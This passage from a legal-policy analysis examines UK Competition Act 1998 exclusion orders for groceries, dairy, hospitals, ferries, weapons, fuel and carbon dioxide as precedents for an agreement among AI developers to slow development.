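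The December order applied paragraph 7 more loosely. In March the shelves were already empty, but in December disruption was only a possibility, and the Secretary of State was still satisfied that the reasons were exceptional and compelling. The precedent helps AI developers, whose case would also rest largely on harm that has not happened. It helps only partly, though, because the government expected any food disruption to come within weeks and pass within months, and had seen something similar that spring.

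The later order reused most of the March order's text. Companies no longer had to link the disruption to coronavirus or any other particular cause, but they had to describe it when they notified an agreement. The order added a ninth activity, sharing information about the daily passage of groceries through UK ports, and dropped the separate protection for logistics providers. It also expired on a fixed date, 31 March 2021, which avoided the problem of ending the exclusion by notice.

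This time the department explained more fully why companies needed to act together, arguing that purchase limits were likely to work better if supermarkets imposed them jointly. This is plausible, because if only one chain rations pasta, its customers go to its rivals, whose shelves then empty faster. But section 9 exempts a restriction only if it is indispensable, which is a higher standard than "more effective".

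The order came into force on 11 January 2021, 24 days after the government laid it, so it respected the 21-day convention. The government backdated the exclusion to 17 December so that it would also cover companies preparing for trouble over Christmas and the New Year.

The Joint Committee drew this order to the attention of both Houses on 10 February 2021 for failing to comply with proper legislative practice, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020 Work package* (2021). The fault was probably minor. The order defined critical workers by reference to a government document but gave only a web address for it. That month the government issued a correction slip to the order (2021), adding a postal address for requesting hard copies. Parliament's scrutiny ended on 22 February, according to its timeline for the order, and neither House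 annulled it.

The order expired at the end of March 2021. The government revoked it on 29 July 2021 through the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021, according to a later official copy of the December order.

### Whether the orders were needed, and whether they did harm

The government does not appear to have published any study of whether the March order kept shelves fuller or cost shoppers money. The dates in Asda's letter give some reason to doubt that the order was essential, because the chains had been sharing stock information for three weeks before it came into force, despite the ban. Some of what they notified might also have been lawful without the order, since a supermarket hardly needs an agreement with its rivals to compare a government list with its own customer records.

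The better argument for the order is that the companies could not have been sure of this. They were making decisions within days and had asked for protection. Some might have withdrawn from the joint arrangements if the government had refused, though nobody can say how many.

The case for the December order is weaker. The government's *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)* has no section for it, which suggests that nobody notified an agreement, despite the disruption that followed. Three days after Scully signed the order, France closed its border to lorries from the UK for about two days because of a new variant of the virus.

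The main worry was harm to small shops. In its memorandum on the December order, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy accepted that large retailers could gain an advantage by sharing information that small ones never saw, and by learning how their competitors worked. It argued that the ban on sharing costs and prices limited the harm, and that small retailers could also make and notify agreements. The second argument is not very convincing, because the department had reported three months earlier that the businesses using the March order were large retailers and wholesale distributors.

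In April 2020, Bristows warned companies not to coordinate so closely that they would struggle to unravel their arrangements afterwards. The supermarkets could easily end a purchase limit, but they would still know how much stock a rival held and how it coped with a shortage. Neither order required the chains to delete what they had learned about each other, or to keep it away from the staff who set prices.

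## Dairy: an order that touched output

In the spring of 2020, dairy farmers could not find enough buyers for their milk, even though shops were short of foods such as pasta. The order that Paul Scully made for the dairy industry on 30 April therefore went further than the one for groceries and let rivals agree to produce less. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *COVID-19 UK competition law exemption for dairy industry comes to an end*, lists limiting output or supply alongside price fixing, market sharing and bid rigging as conduct for which an individual can go to prison for up to five years. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would also limit output, so the dairy order is an important precedent for them.

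### Why farmers were pouring milk away

Cafés, restaurants and pubs closed in March 2020, and the companies that processed milk for them lost their market. The UK's dairy farmers were producing over 40 million litres a day. On 17 April the government announced that it would relax competition law for them (Defra, *Additional support for dairy industry during coronavirus response*, 2020).

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus)* (2020) why processors could not simply turn the surplus into butter or milk powder. People in the UK consume half of the country's milk fresh, and the industry had built its plants for that. Staff were off sick or isolating, and it was the start of the "spring flush", when cows give about 12% more milk than their annual average. Raw milk spoils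 quickly, and cows need milking even when demand falls.

On 27 April two industry bodies gave the government an estimate that lost demand came to 2 million litres a day, or roughly 5% of production. They were Dairy UK (2020), the processors' trade association, and the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which farmers and processors fund through a levy. The worst point had come in early April, when panic buying stopped and shops' sales dipped. Prices for milk sold outside long-term contracts fell to their lowest since at least 2014, and some sellers reportedly gave milk away.

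Farmers threw away much less milk than one might infer from these figures. Dairy Industries' *RABDF survey highlights UK dairy losses* (2020) reports that a farmers' association survey found a little over a million litres discarded between 6 and 20 April, which is what the whole country produced in about 36 minutes.

Dairy farmers lost far more money to price cuts than to discarded milk. In *The financial impact of Coronavirus on dairy farmers*, Gooderham and Clayton (2020) estimated for the AHDB that farmers in Great Britain lost £9.4 million in April. Price cuts accounted for over £7 million of this, requests to produce less for about £1.9 million, and discarded milk for £280,000. More than 5,200 of about 9,200 farmers took a price cut, and nearly 500 had collections cancelled.

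### Who could agree, and on what

Article 2 of the UK Government's *The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) defines "dairy produce suppliers" as farmers who produce and sell milk, businesses that process it or make other milk products, and anyone else who buys and sells these products between the farm and the consumer. One agreement could therefore include a farmer, a cheesemaker and a supermarket. The milk had to come from cows, so the order did not cover goat and sheep farmers.

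Article 3 let these suppliers cooperate in six ways to use the industry's capacity better and avoid dumping milk:

- sharing information on surplus milk, stocks and total customer demand;
- sharing information on spare capacity for processing, storing and drying milk;
- sharing staff or bringing in workers from other industries;
- sharing facilities or coordinating the use of new ones;
- coordinating the processing and storage of surplus milk;
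- sharing information about the services that logistics companies were providing.

The order also allowed suppliers to coordinate a temporary reduction in milk production and share advice on how best to dispose of milk. Both activities had to aim to avoid the disposal of surplus milk or limit the environmental damage from it. Under article 4, logistics companies could share labour, facilities and information about available workers and delivery vehicles, but only with each other.

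Like the groceries order, the dairy order also banned sharing information about costs or pricing. St John's Chambers (2020) noted this ban in all the pandemic orders then in force. It was more awkward for milk than for groceries, because milk buyers often use price to control how much farmers produce. Some pay a lower "B" price for litres above an agreed volume, and that price falls with the wider market. Two processors could have agreed that their farmers should produce 3% less, but neither could have told the other what it would pay for litres above the agreed volume.

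Articles 5 and 6 contained the exclusion and backdated it to 1 April, although the order took effect on 2 May. They also repeated the groceries order's condition that an agreement must not restrict competition in any other way. Articles 8 and 9 repeated that order's 14-day notification deadline and public register.

### A fixed end, and an argument about an earlier one

Unlike the March groceries order, the dairy order had a fixed end date, expiring under article 10 after three months, on 1 August 2020. Article 7 also allowed the exclusion to be ended earlier by ministerial notice, through the same kind of procedure as in the groceries order.

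Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments objected to the provision for ending the exclusion early. BEIS had argued that Parliament would have meant an "emergency reserve power" to be read widely, leaving the minister "some small elements of discretion of an administrative kind". The committee replied that "turning legislation on and off is a legislative function" and that the length of the exclusion was central to the order. It did not object to the fixed end date or the permission to cut production. The lack of objection to production cuts has some value for AI developers, though the committee checks only whether an order is legal, not whether the policy is good.

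Nobody else in Parliament seems to have examined the point closely. In the House of Lords, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *14th Report of Session 2019–21* (2020) listed the temporary reduction of milk production among its examples without comment. Three days after the joint committee published its criticism, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and five Labour colleagues tabled a motion to annul the order. The motion's text, published by UK Parliament (2020), gives no reason. According to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020), the period for objections ended on 21 June without an annulment. The motion lapsed the following April, almost nine months after the order had expired.

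### The permission to produce less

The dairy order shows that an exclusion order can permit limits on output, since Article 3(3)(a) let competing suppliers agree to reduce milk output. The supermarkets' purchase limits, by contrast, shared out scarce goods among customers without reducing the total on sale.

The permission was narrow. It covered only milk as it came from the cow, so cheesemakers could not have used it to agree to make less cheese. The reduction had to be temporary and take place while coronavirus was disrupting demand. The agreement also had to be intended to deal with "surplus milk", which the order defined as milk "excess to customer demand". Suppliers who agreed to produce less than their customers wanted would have struggled to meet that condition. Nor could suppliers coordinate to drive another supplier out of the market.

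The order lacked other limits that a cautious drafter might have added. It set no maximum reduction and did not require suppliers to try finding spare processing capacity first. It did not cover coordination that had the object of removing a competitor, but a cut that only had that effect could still qualify. The definition of surplus was incomplete because demand depends on price and the order did not say at what price milk became surplus. The order lifted only the Chapter I prohibition and did not mention the criminal offence, so individuals who agreed to cut output would have needed separate advice about that.

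### What the government said about consumers

BEIS argued that the order would help consumers once cafés reopened, and did not claim that shoppers would gain immediately. If farmers went out of business before then, it said, the country would have too little capacity, processors would run short of milk and prices would rise. Keeping farms going would reduce that risk for both consumers and the hospitality trade. The department also cited an environmental benefit, because dumped milk can pollute land and rivers.

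BEIS also wrote that, without the order, the glut would probably not have lowered milk prices for consumers, because farmers would have disposed of the surplus before it reached the shops.

That is only partly convincing. The figures sent to Defra three days before Scully made the order show that wholesale prices fell in April by 30% for cream and 18% for butter. Bakeries and food manufacturers that bought those products were presumably benefiting from the lower prices, and an agreement to produce less milk would have taken away some of that benefit. The department didn't weigh this loss. As with groceries, it neither published a full impact assessment nor consulted formally.

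BEIS reasoned about the risk to competition much as it had for groceries, but this time it weighed that risk against lost capacity and pollution.

### What the industry did with the order

Morgan Lewis found only two notifications under the order, both from Dairy UK and both about surveys of spare capacity. Nobody notified an agreement to reduce production.

The surveys show that legal protection can affect whether companies coordinate. Many supermarkets had started coordinating before they had any, but Dairy UK would not begin without clearance. On 21 April a Defra official emailed Dairy UK to say that the order would be retrospective and that "you should consider the changes to be effective now". The email had no legal force, so if the minister had changed their mind, Dairy UK would have had only an official's assurance to show a court.

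The first survey went out on 24 April. It asked processors how much milk they expected to discard and how much spare capacity they had. One member of staff handled the replies, and Dairy UK shared only combined, anonymous results, with one exception. It gave companies that expected to dump milk the names of those with room for more, but not the amount of room. (The association's chairman had also told members that the data would help to make the case for financial support from the Treasury, which was not among the purposes the order allowed.)

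The thirty-two companies that replied reported spare capacity well above the volume of milk they expected to discard. On 27 April, three days before Scully made the order, Defra received the summary, which said that "no systemic industry wide problem of milk disposals" was expected.

Dairy UK had until 16 May to notify surveys that began before the order came into force, but its letter is dated 22 May. On a strict reading, the first survey lost its protection, though an exchange of anonymous totals may not have needed any. In its second notification, on 29 May, Dairy UK (2020) reported that no company now expected to dump milk and said that the government could withdraw the order. The government let it run to its fixed end. That was defensible, since most cafés and pubs were still closed and demand was still disrupted, but by then there was little need for the permission to cut production.

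Jack (2020), in *Spring milk curbing reduces production forecast*, estimated for the AHDB that efforts to reduce supply cut output by about 55 million litres in April and May, or roughly 2%. If demand stayed down by 2 million litres a day, the cuts offset nearly half of that drop. BEIS had expected much less, describing the effect of changing cows' diets as "marginal".

But these cuts don't appear to have come from agreements between rivals. About 40% of the companies in Dairy UK's first survey had measures to reduce production. Three had asked their farmers to cut back voluntarily, one said its farmers were doing so on their own initiative, and the others relied on existing price formulas. By 29 April, the day before Scully made the order, buyers had already asked 2,200 farmers to produce less. Each buyer had a good reason to do this alone, because it was paying for milk it could not sell.

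Farmers wanted money more than permission to coordinate. NFU's *Government support for dairy sector scrutinised through EFRA inquiry* reports that the farmers' union thanked the government for relaxing competition law but complained that a separate support fund was too small and came too late.

### How far the precedent goes

The dairy order makes it hard to argue that paragraph 7 can never cover an agreement between competitors to limit output, because a minister was satisfied that there were exceptional and compelling reasons to allow one. The order is a weak precedent in other respects. Nobody notified an agreement to cut production, so there is no evidence of how one would have worked or whether the coordination would have extended to prices.

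The order limits the permission to three months and ties it to an existing surplus and a temporary disruption. The memorandum adds that milk is perishable and that dumping it causes pollution. Those reasons are not conditions of the order, but a court reviewing a similar decision would look for reasons like them. The two documents describe a case in which customers lost very little, because nobody was going to drink the milk that farmers stopped producing. AI developers could not make the same argument for a slowdown agreement, because it would hold back models that customers want.

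Farming is also a special case because the dairy order extended an existing tolerance of coordination. The Competition Act already had a standing exclusion for farming, and Morgan Lewis notes that the European Commission was letting EU milk producers plan production together until November 2020. Technology companies have no comparable tradition of tolerance.

AI developers might have a stronger case than milk buyers for needing an agreement, because a developer that slowed down alone would risk losing business to its rivals. Milk buyers could cut back alone without losing customers, so it is doubtful that the ban was stopping them.

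The order could expire on a set date, but some cuts in milk output could last longer. A cow that a farmer had stopped milking early would give no more milk until she next calved, and one sent to slaughter would give none again. In June, Jack cut the AHDB's production forecast for the year to the following spring by 83 million litres, partly for these reasons.

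## Health services and the Solent ferries

Private hospitals in England notified agreements that limited whom they could treat, whereas no dairy company notified an agreement to produce less. In March 2020 the hospitals made their beds, staff and equipment available to the National Health Service (NHS), and many of their own patients had to wait. At 1 pm on 27 March, Paul Scully made an order to protect this cooperation. The groceries order was made at the same time, as was a third order that let the companies running ferries to the Isle of Wight coordinate their timetables.

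### The hospitals' agreement with the NHS

The main agreement dates from 12 March, fifteen days before the order. NHS England, which commissions health care in England, negotiated it with 27 private hospital operators through their trade association, the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020). The association notified the government on 9 April. The operators ranged from large chains such as Spire and Nuffield Health to single hospitals such as the London Clinic.

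Together the hospitals offered 7,925 beds, with the staff, diagnostic services and management to run them. They would take over urgent operations and cancer treatment from the NHS so that it could concentrate on the sickest patients. They would also admit emergency patients, convert day-surgery units into wards and treat people with COVID-19 who needed oxygen. From 15 April the only patients they could treat outside the arrangement were those specifically agreed with the NHS, such as people with urgent cancers. In return, NHS England would pay the full cost, and the hospitals would let it inspect their accounts.

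A contract between NHS England and one hospital company would seldom restrict competition. The legal risk arose because the hospitals together agreed a common negotiating position and a common approach to pricing, which was to charge the NHS what the service cost them. The network took the common position to simplify the negotiations. That is a reason of convenience, although separate talks with 27 companies could have taken weeks that the NHS did not have.

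The government's case for the order rested more on what would happen locally. In the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients)* (2020), officials expected hospitals to share staff and sensitive information and to discuss how to divide up services in each area. They accepted the same long-term risk to competition as in the groceries order, but thought the risk of patients dying for lack of treatment outweighed it.

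### What the English order permitted

*The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2020), statutory instrument 2020/368, covered any "independent provider", meaning anyone outside the NHS who provides health services for it. These providers could make agreements with NHS England, with other NHS bodies or with each other, as long as the purpose was to help the NHS deal with the effects of coronavirus on patients in England. The order listed five qualifying activities:

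- sharing information about capacity for particular health services, including staff and facilities;
- coordinating where staff worked;
- sharing or lending facilities, a term that covered premises, vehicles, materials and equipment;
- buying goods, equipment or services jointly, including the services of staff;
- agreeing which hospitals would carry out which activities, either generally or in a particular area.

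The last of these is market sharing, which the CMA lists as a restriction by object. It expressly included agreements "to limit or expand the scale or range of health services", so Scully had permitted competitors to limit what they supplied a month before he made the dairy order.

The hospitals used this permission to make a second agreement on 22 April, which the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020) notified eight days later. They had some surplus capacity by then, and they agreed, with NHS England's consent, how to allocate it among insured and self-paying patients. Serious and urgent cases would go ahead, possibly at a different hospital from the usual one, while "normal" cases would continue to wait. Each hospital would separately tell each insurer how much room it had that week.

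This is closer to a slowdown agreement than anything that supermarkets or dairy companies notified, because competitors agreed to make some paying customers wait for a service they wanted. But the hospitals held back routine treatment to keep room for sicker people, so the benefit was immediate and easy to identify. AI developers could make a similar argument only if they moved the staff and computing power freed by a slowdown to something more urgent, such as safety research.

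### Costs could go to the NHS but not to rivals

The order did not protect the sharing of cost or price information "between independent providers". The groceries order banned any sharing of such information, but this narrower wording let each hospital disclose its costs to the NHS. The hospitals sent their figures in confidence to the accountancy firm KPMG, which acted for NHS England. The network wrote that its members had not shared financial data with each other. AI developers could likewise send sensitive test results to a trusted body that did not pass them on to competitors.

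Some of what the hospitals notified on 9 April was less clearly within the order. They planned to agree "consistent pricing" for consultants and temporary staff. The order allowed joint purchasing of staff services, but it is hard to see how hospitals could settle on consistent rates without learning what the others paid. Their common approach to charging the NHS was not on the order's list of qualifying activities. It was unlikely to harm the NHS, since the hospitals had agreed to charge no more than their costs, but the order made no exception for agreements that kept prices low.

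Paying the full cost of private hospitals became harder to justify as the number of COVID-19 patients fell. The Independent Healthcare Providers Network (2020) notified a renegotiated contract on 22 October, explaining that the NHS needed to secure value for money while it was meeting all the hospitals' operating costs. Hospitals could now treat more private patients, and the income would reduce the NHS's bill. NHS England obtained a guaranteed minimum reduction, based on a formula. Nine operators, most of them in London, had left the contract. The network described the new rules on costs as principles and gave no total in either notification, so the public could see the terms of the arrangement but not its total cost.

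Under the new contract, the hospitals would also release a "substantially common proportion" of their capacity for private patients. In an ordinary market, competitors that agreed to offer customers the same share of their capacity would be jointly limiting output. In this case, NHS England set the limit according to how many beds it expected to need.

Most of the operators had signed on 10 September, six weeks before the notification, but the order allowed only 14 days to notify. The hospitals could have argued that they were only amending an agreement they had already notified, but the order did not mention amendments, so on a strict reading it did not protect the new terms.

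### The disruption period

The order tied every qualifying activity to a "healthcare disruption period", which began on 1 March 2020. The Secretary of State would end the period by notice, as in the March groceries order, and had to do so after concluding that coronavirus was no longer causing or threatening significant disruption to health services. Ending the period also ended the exclusion, which the Secretary of State could not then restart.

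The ferry order had a similar period. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments first objected to such notices on 20 May 2020, over the Welsh health order, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in Wales) (Coronavirus)* (2020).

The department defended the dairy order by arguing that paragraph 7(2) lets a minister exclude agreements "only in specified circumstances". It said the circumstance here was continuing disruption, and the notice merely recorded that the disruption had ended. It added that the minister's belief would have to be reasonable. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments rejected this defence. In the same report, it criticised emergency rules on controlled drugs that ministers could turn on and off by announcement. It pointed out that the government could have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is meant for emergencies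 and does allow ministers to give themselves such powers.

The *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order 2020* removed the notice procedure from the health and ferry orders too, and with it the minister's duty to end the exclusions. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy promised instead to keep the disruption periods under constant review.

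The hospitals' contracts expired on 31 March 2021, but the English and Welsh orders stayed in force until 29 July. The English order lasted 16 months, although the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy had expected it to last less than 12. The delay probably did no harm because, according to the department, the coordination had already ended. But for four months hospitals could have made new agreements under an exclusion that the government no longer thought necessary.

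### Wales, and a second order for England

Scully made the Welsh order, statutory instrument 2020/435, on 17 April 2020. Wales runs its own health service, but competition law is a matter for the UK government. *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in Wales) (Coronavirus)* (2020) listed the same five activities, had the same restriction on cost and price information, and also applied to agreements made from 1 March. The main difference was that an association of private hospitals could make a protected agreement with any NHS body in Wales, rather than only with NHS England as in the English order. The Welsh Health Specialised Services Committee, part of the Welsh NHS, managed the contracts.

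Scully made another order for England, statutory instrument 2022/124, on 10 February 2022. *The Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (BAILII, 2022) repeats the earlier order's purpose, parties and activities almost word for word. The exclusion applied retrospectively from 7 December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading quickly in England, and expired on 31 March 2022. These dates suggest that the government was responding to Omicron.

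The fixed expiry date was the main change from 2020, and it avoided both the dispute over notices and the risk that the exclusion would outlast its purpose. The timing was odd because the order came into force on 9 March and so covered about three months of past agreements but only 23 days of new ones. While the government observed the 21-day convention, any hospitals that were already cooperating had to trust that the exclusion would take effect.

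Outside scrutiny came too late to affect what the hospitals did. Parliament's procedure for the order ended on 1 April, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* (2022), and the government added the order's agreements to the public register three weeks later. An AI order that was equally short and mostly retrospective would leave Parliament very little to decide.

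### The Solent ferries

The Isle of Wight lies across the Solent, a strait off England's south coast, and has no bridge or tunnel to the mainland. Hovertravel, Red Funnel and Wightlink carried all its passengers and freight, including medical supplies and residents travelling to hospital. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus)* (2020) warned that falling demand and staff absences could prevent the companies from running these services. The companies might need a joint timetable to maintain even a minimal service.

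The *Competition Act 1998 (Solent Maritime Crossings) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (SI 2020/370) let the ferry companies coordinate timetables and routes and share labour or facilities, but not exchange information about costs or prices. It applied to agreements made from 16 March. The companies were the only competitors on these crossings, and timetables and routes are much of what ferry companies compete on, so they would have struggled to meet the section 9 condition about not eliminating competition. The department nevertheless called the permitted activities narrow. The order listed the companies by name and registration number, which limited the exclusion to them but meant that a new ferry company could not have joined without an amendment. An order that named today's frontier AI developers would have the same drawback, and new competitors are more likely in that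 industry.

The companies reached an agreement in May 2020 and replaced it in February 2021. In *Cross Solent Transport Disruption* (2021), the Isle of Wight Transport Infrastructure Board notified the government of the new version and explained that it had helped the companies reach agreement. The board and the island's council had agreed with the companies what service to provide. The board addressed its letter to the housing secretary rather than the business secretary, which should not have mattered legally. The government revoked the order in July 2021, on the same day as the health orders, because the severe disruption to the ferries had eased.

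### The state's part in the cooperation

Defra hosted the supermarkets' discussions, but no customer took part, and the government's register recorded what the supermarkets had chosen to describe. NHS England, by contrast, was the hospitals' main customer, so it had a strong reason to resist terms that suited only them. It could see how their agreement was working, since it could inspect their accounts and local NHS organisations led decisions about which patients went where. Under the renegotiated contract, it could also require the hospitals to return to emergency arrangements, nationally or in one area.

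The orders did not require public bodies to be involved. Two private hospitals could have made a protected agreement without any NHS body, as long as its purpose was to help the NHS, and the ferry companies could have agreed on a timetable without the council. A minister could require this involvement in an AI order by using paragraph 7(2) to protect only agreements that a named public body had joined or approved.

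That would still not guarantee that everyone's interests were represented. NHS England wanted capacity for NHS patients, but neither the private patients whose routine treatment had to wait nor their insurers were parties to the agreement. Similarly, a government that wanted early access to powerful models for its own purposes might accept terms that were worse for other customers or smaller developers.

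The ferries are probably the better model for AI. The UK government buys too little from frontier AI developers to have the influence over them that NHS England had over the hospitals. But a public body with technical expertise, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could bring the developers together and check what they shared, much as the island's board did with the ferry companies.

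## Orders outside the pandemic: weapons, fuel, carbon dioxide and football

Ministers used paragraph 7 for defence contracts more than a decade before COVID-19, and they have also used it for petrol deliveries, carbon dioxide and televised football. They signed some of these orders when there was no emergency, and the football order protected neither lives nor essential supplies. These orders are therefore a better guide than the pandemic orders to how broadly "exceptional and compelling" can be interpreted.

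### Weapons: an order to keep skills in the country

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007*, statutory instrument 2007/1896, came into force on 3 August 2007. John Hutton, then business secretary, made the order so that arms companies could cooperate on "complex weapons", meaning weapons developed or made for the UK government that used guidance systems to hit their targets precisely. Guided missiles would qualify, but the order did not cover torpedoes.

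The order protected "Team CW", which consisted of the Secretary of State and any company that had skills in researching, making or supporting such weapons and a contract in which the Secretary of State named it as a member. The government decided which companies could join, and it could add new ones without amending the order.

Hutton lifted the Chapter I and Chapter II prohibitions. Members could make agreements about complex weapons with each other or with outsiders, provided that the purpose was both to protect the UK's essential security interests and to maintain or develop the relevant skills. Any restriction of competition had to stay within the market for these weapons. The order did not limit the type of agreement within that market, so even price agreements could qualify. The order had no end date, and companies did not have to notify anyone of their agreements.

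The Ministry of Defence had warned in its *Defence Industrial Strategy* of 2005 that spending on these weapons was about to fall sharply, and that the country could lose the ability to make and upgrade them. There was no crisis in 2007 that the public would have recognised. The order gives no reasons beyond a statement that the Secretary of State was satisfied that the legal test was met. Presumably the argument was that national security made the case exceptional and the difficulty of rebuilding lost skills made it compelling.

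The government was also the customer, which helped. If the members of Team CW had used their freedom to overcharge, they would have been overcharging the Ministry of Defence, which could have refused to sign the contract. AI developers could cite the weapons order as a precedent for acting early on a slow-moving threat to security, but they sell to millions of people who would have no say in the terms.

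Edward Davey, a junior business minister, revoked the order with effect from 30 December 2011. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011* gives no reason. One possible explanation is that the Ministry of Defence had less need for a team of rival companies after it signed a long-term agreement for this work in 2010 with a single company, the missile maker MBDA.

Ministers made two other defence orders in the same period. Statutory instrument 2006/605 covered the maintenance and repair of surface warships, and 2008/1820 covered nuclear submarines. In both industries, a few companies depended on the Ministry of Defence for their work.

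### Fuel: an order that waits for a crisis

In September 2000 fuel tax protesters blockaded refineries and depots, and petrol stations ran dry. On 29 September the government drew up a memorandum of understanding with the oil companies, road hauliers, the police and the trade unions. Under it, they would jointly manage fuel distribution in any future disruption and give priority to essential users, such as the emergency services and food suppliers.

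Seven oil companies asked the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, whether this pact was lawful. In *Memorandum of Understanding on the supply of oil fuels in an emergency* (2001), the OFT found that it restricted competition by object, because it limited and shared markets. Neither the government's signature nor the parties' good intentions changed that finding.

The OFT nevertheless exempted the pact under section 9 for ten years. It reasoned that in a shortage fuel would otherwise go to the highest bidder, while under the pact it would go where the public most needed it. The OFT read "consumers" fairly generously, counting both the essential users who benefited directly and everyone who relies on ambulances, food deliveries and public transport.

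Smaller fuel sellers were alarmed because the seven companies had 95% of the country's refining capacity in 1999 and also competed with them at the pump. One large independent supplier feared "a platform for the legal destruction of independent retailers". The OFT responded by setting conditions that required each essential user to get fuel from its normal supplier wherever practicable and allowed companies to use the information they exchanged only to deal with an emergency. The regulator could also attend the planning meetings and see the documents.

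The exemption was due to end in September 2010. By then the regulator no longer granted individual exemptions, so the oil companies could not renew it. This is probably why the government used paragraph 7. Norman Lamb, a junior business minister, made *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012*, statutory instrument 2012/710, on 6 March 2012.

Lamb's order is a standing one, and its protection works in two stages. The first covers a "qualifying protocol", an agreement between the Secretary of State and one or more others about distributing fuel in a disruption. The protocol is always protected, so the companies can plan together before a disruption occurs. It must provide that it becomes active only when the Secretary of State decides there is a fuel supply disruption, and that it stays active only while the disruption lasts.

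The second stage covers what the companies do during the crisis. Once the protocol is active, its parties can make further agreements with each other, but only to carry out the protocol in that disruption. These agreements may restrict competition only in the market for the affected fuel. If diesel ran short, for example, the companies could not agree to divide up the market for an unaffected fuel. The order does not lift the Chapter II prohibition, so a refiner that abused a dominant position in a crisis would still be breaking the law.

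The minister's decision activates the agreement without changing the law. This drafting probably avoids the objection that the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments raised in 2020 to ending exclusions by notice, and a drafter could use the same approach in an AI order.

The protocol is also easy to activate, because "disruption" includes the threat of a significant disruption and the minister does not have to consult Parliament or the CMA first.

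#### The shortage of September 2021

Drivers began queuing for petrol in September 2021, after reports that a shortage of lorry drivers was delaying deliveries. On 26 September the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, met fuel company executives and agreed to implement the "Downstream Oil Protocol", according to the UK Government's *Statement following meeting between the Business Secretary and fuel industry*. The companies could then share information and send fuel first to the places that most needed it.

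The government did not need new legislation. The law firms K&L Gates, in *Disapplying Competition Law* (2021), and Simmons & Simmons, in *Panic at the pumps* (2021), identified the protocol as an agreement under the 2012 order. The supermarkets had no such order to rely on in March 2020.

Kwarteng activated a fuel emergency arrangement while saying that there was "plenty of fuel at refineries and terminals". The companies, including Shell, BP and ExxonMobil, also denied that there was a national shortage and blamed a temporary surge in demand. The decision was probably lawful, because the order refers to disruption of the "normal supply" of fuel, and petrol stations can run out even when refineries have plenty. But it shows that a trigger written in general words can apply to quite a mild crisis.

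Outsiders could see very little of what followed. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told readers that it would update its article when more information about the protocol became available. The 2012 order does not require a public register or the notification of agreements, does not ban the sharing of prices, and omits the conditions that the OFT had imposed to protect independent sellers. The protocol may contain similar safeguards, but the order does not require the government to include them.

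The order has no end date, and no minister appears to have revoked it, so Lamb's finding that there were exceptional and compelling reasons has supported an exclusion for more than 14 years. Fuel has flowed normally for most of that time. There was no shortage when Lamb signed the order on 6 March 2012, although drivers were panic-buying petrol over a threatened tanker drivers' strike by the time it came into force on 28 March. The finding therefore makes sense only if "exceptional" describes the event that the order prepares for. On that reading, a minister can make an order before a disaster, as long as the exclusion takes effect only when the disaster happens.

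It is harder to say whether the reasons were compelling. The OFT had already found that this kind of cooperation could meet section 9, so the ban probably would not have prevented it. The order gave the companies certainty and saved the government from negotiating during a crisis. Those are respectable reasons, but they do not show that fuel would have failed to reach hospitals without an exclusion.

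### Carbon dioxide: an order in place of a subsidy

Abattoirs use carbon dioxide to stun pigs and poultry, and food companies use it in packaging and fizzy drinks. About 60% of the UK's supply came from CF Fertilisers, according to MLex's *UK bailout of CF Fertilisers ends as industry strikes CO2 supply deal* (2021). The company produced the gas as a by-product of making fertiliser. In its *Notification to the Department for Business Energy and Industrial Strategy*, CF said it had announced on 15 September 2021 that it was halting both its plants, at Ince in Cheshire and Billingham on Teesside, because the high cost of natural gas had made them unprofitable.

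The government first agreed, on 21 September, to cover CF's losses on carbon dioxide for three weeks, up to a limit. Ministers told CF and the three distributors it supplied, Nippon Gases, Air Liquide and BOC, to use the time to find a solution that the industry would fund itself, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide)* (2021).

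That meant agreeing on purchases that would keep CF's production financially viable. The companies shared information about costs, prices, the volumes they expected to buy, their customers and contract lengths, with the government's knowledge. They reached a deal on 11 October, and CF's American parent company, CF Industries (2021), announced that Billingham would keep running until at least the end of January 2022.

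The government made *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*, statutory instrument 2021/1169, on 20 October. It covered gas from Billingham and from a plant at Wilton, also on Teesside, that belonged to another company, Ensus. The order lifted only the Chapter I prohibition, and it treated two kinds of cooperation differently:

- **The price talks.** CF and the distributors could share information on prices during a "negotiation period", which the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *17th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021) gives as 30 September to 12 October. Any purchase contract that came out of the talks had to end by 31 January 2022.
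- **Sharing out supplies.** Until 31 January 2022, the distributors could also coordinate how they allocated and moved carbon dioxide, and tell each other about shortages. For this they could not share information on costs or prices with each other.

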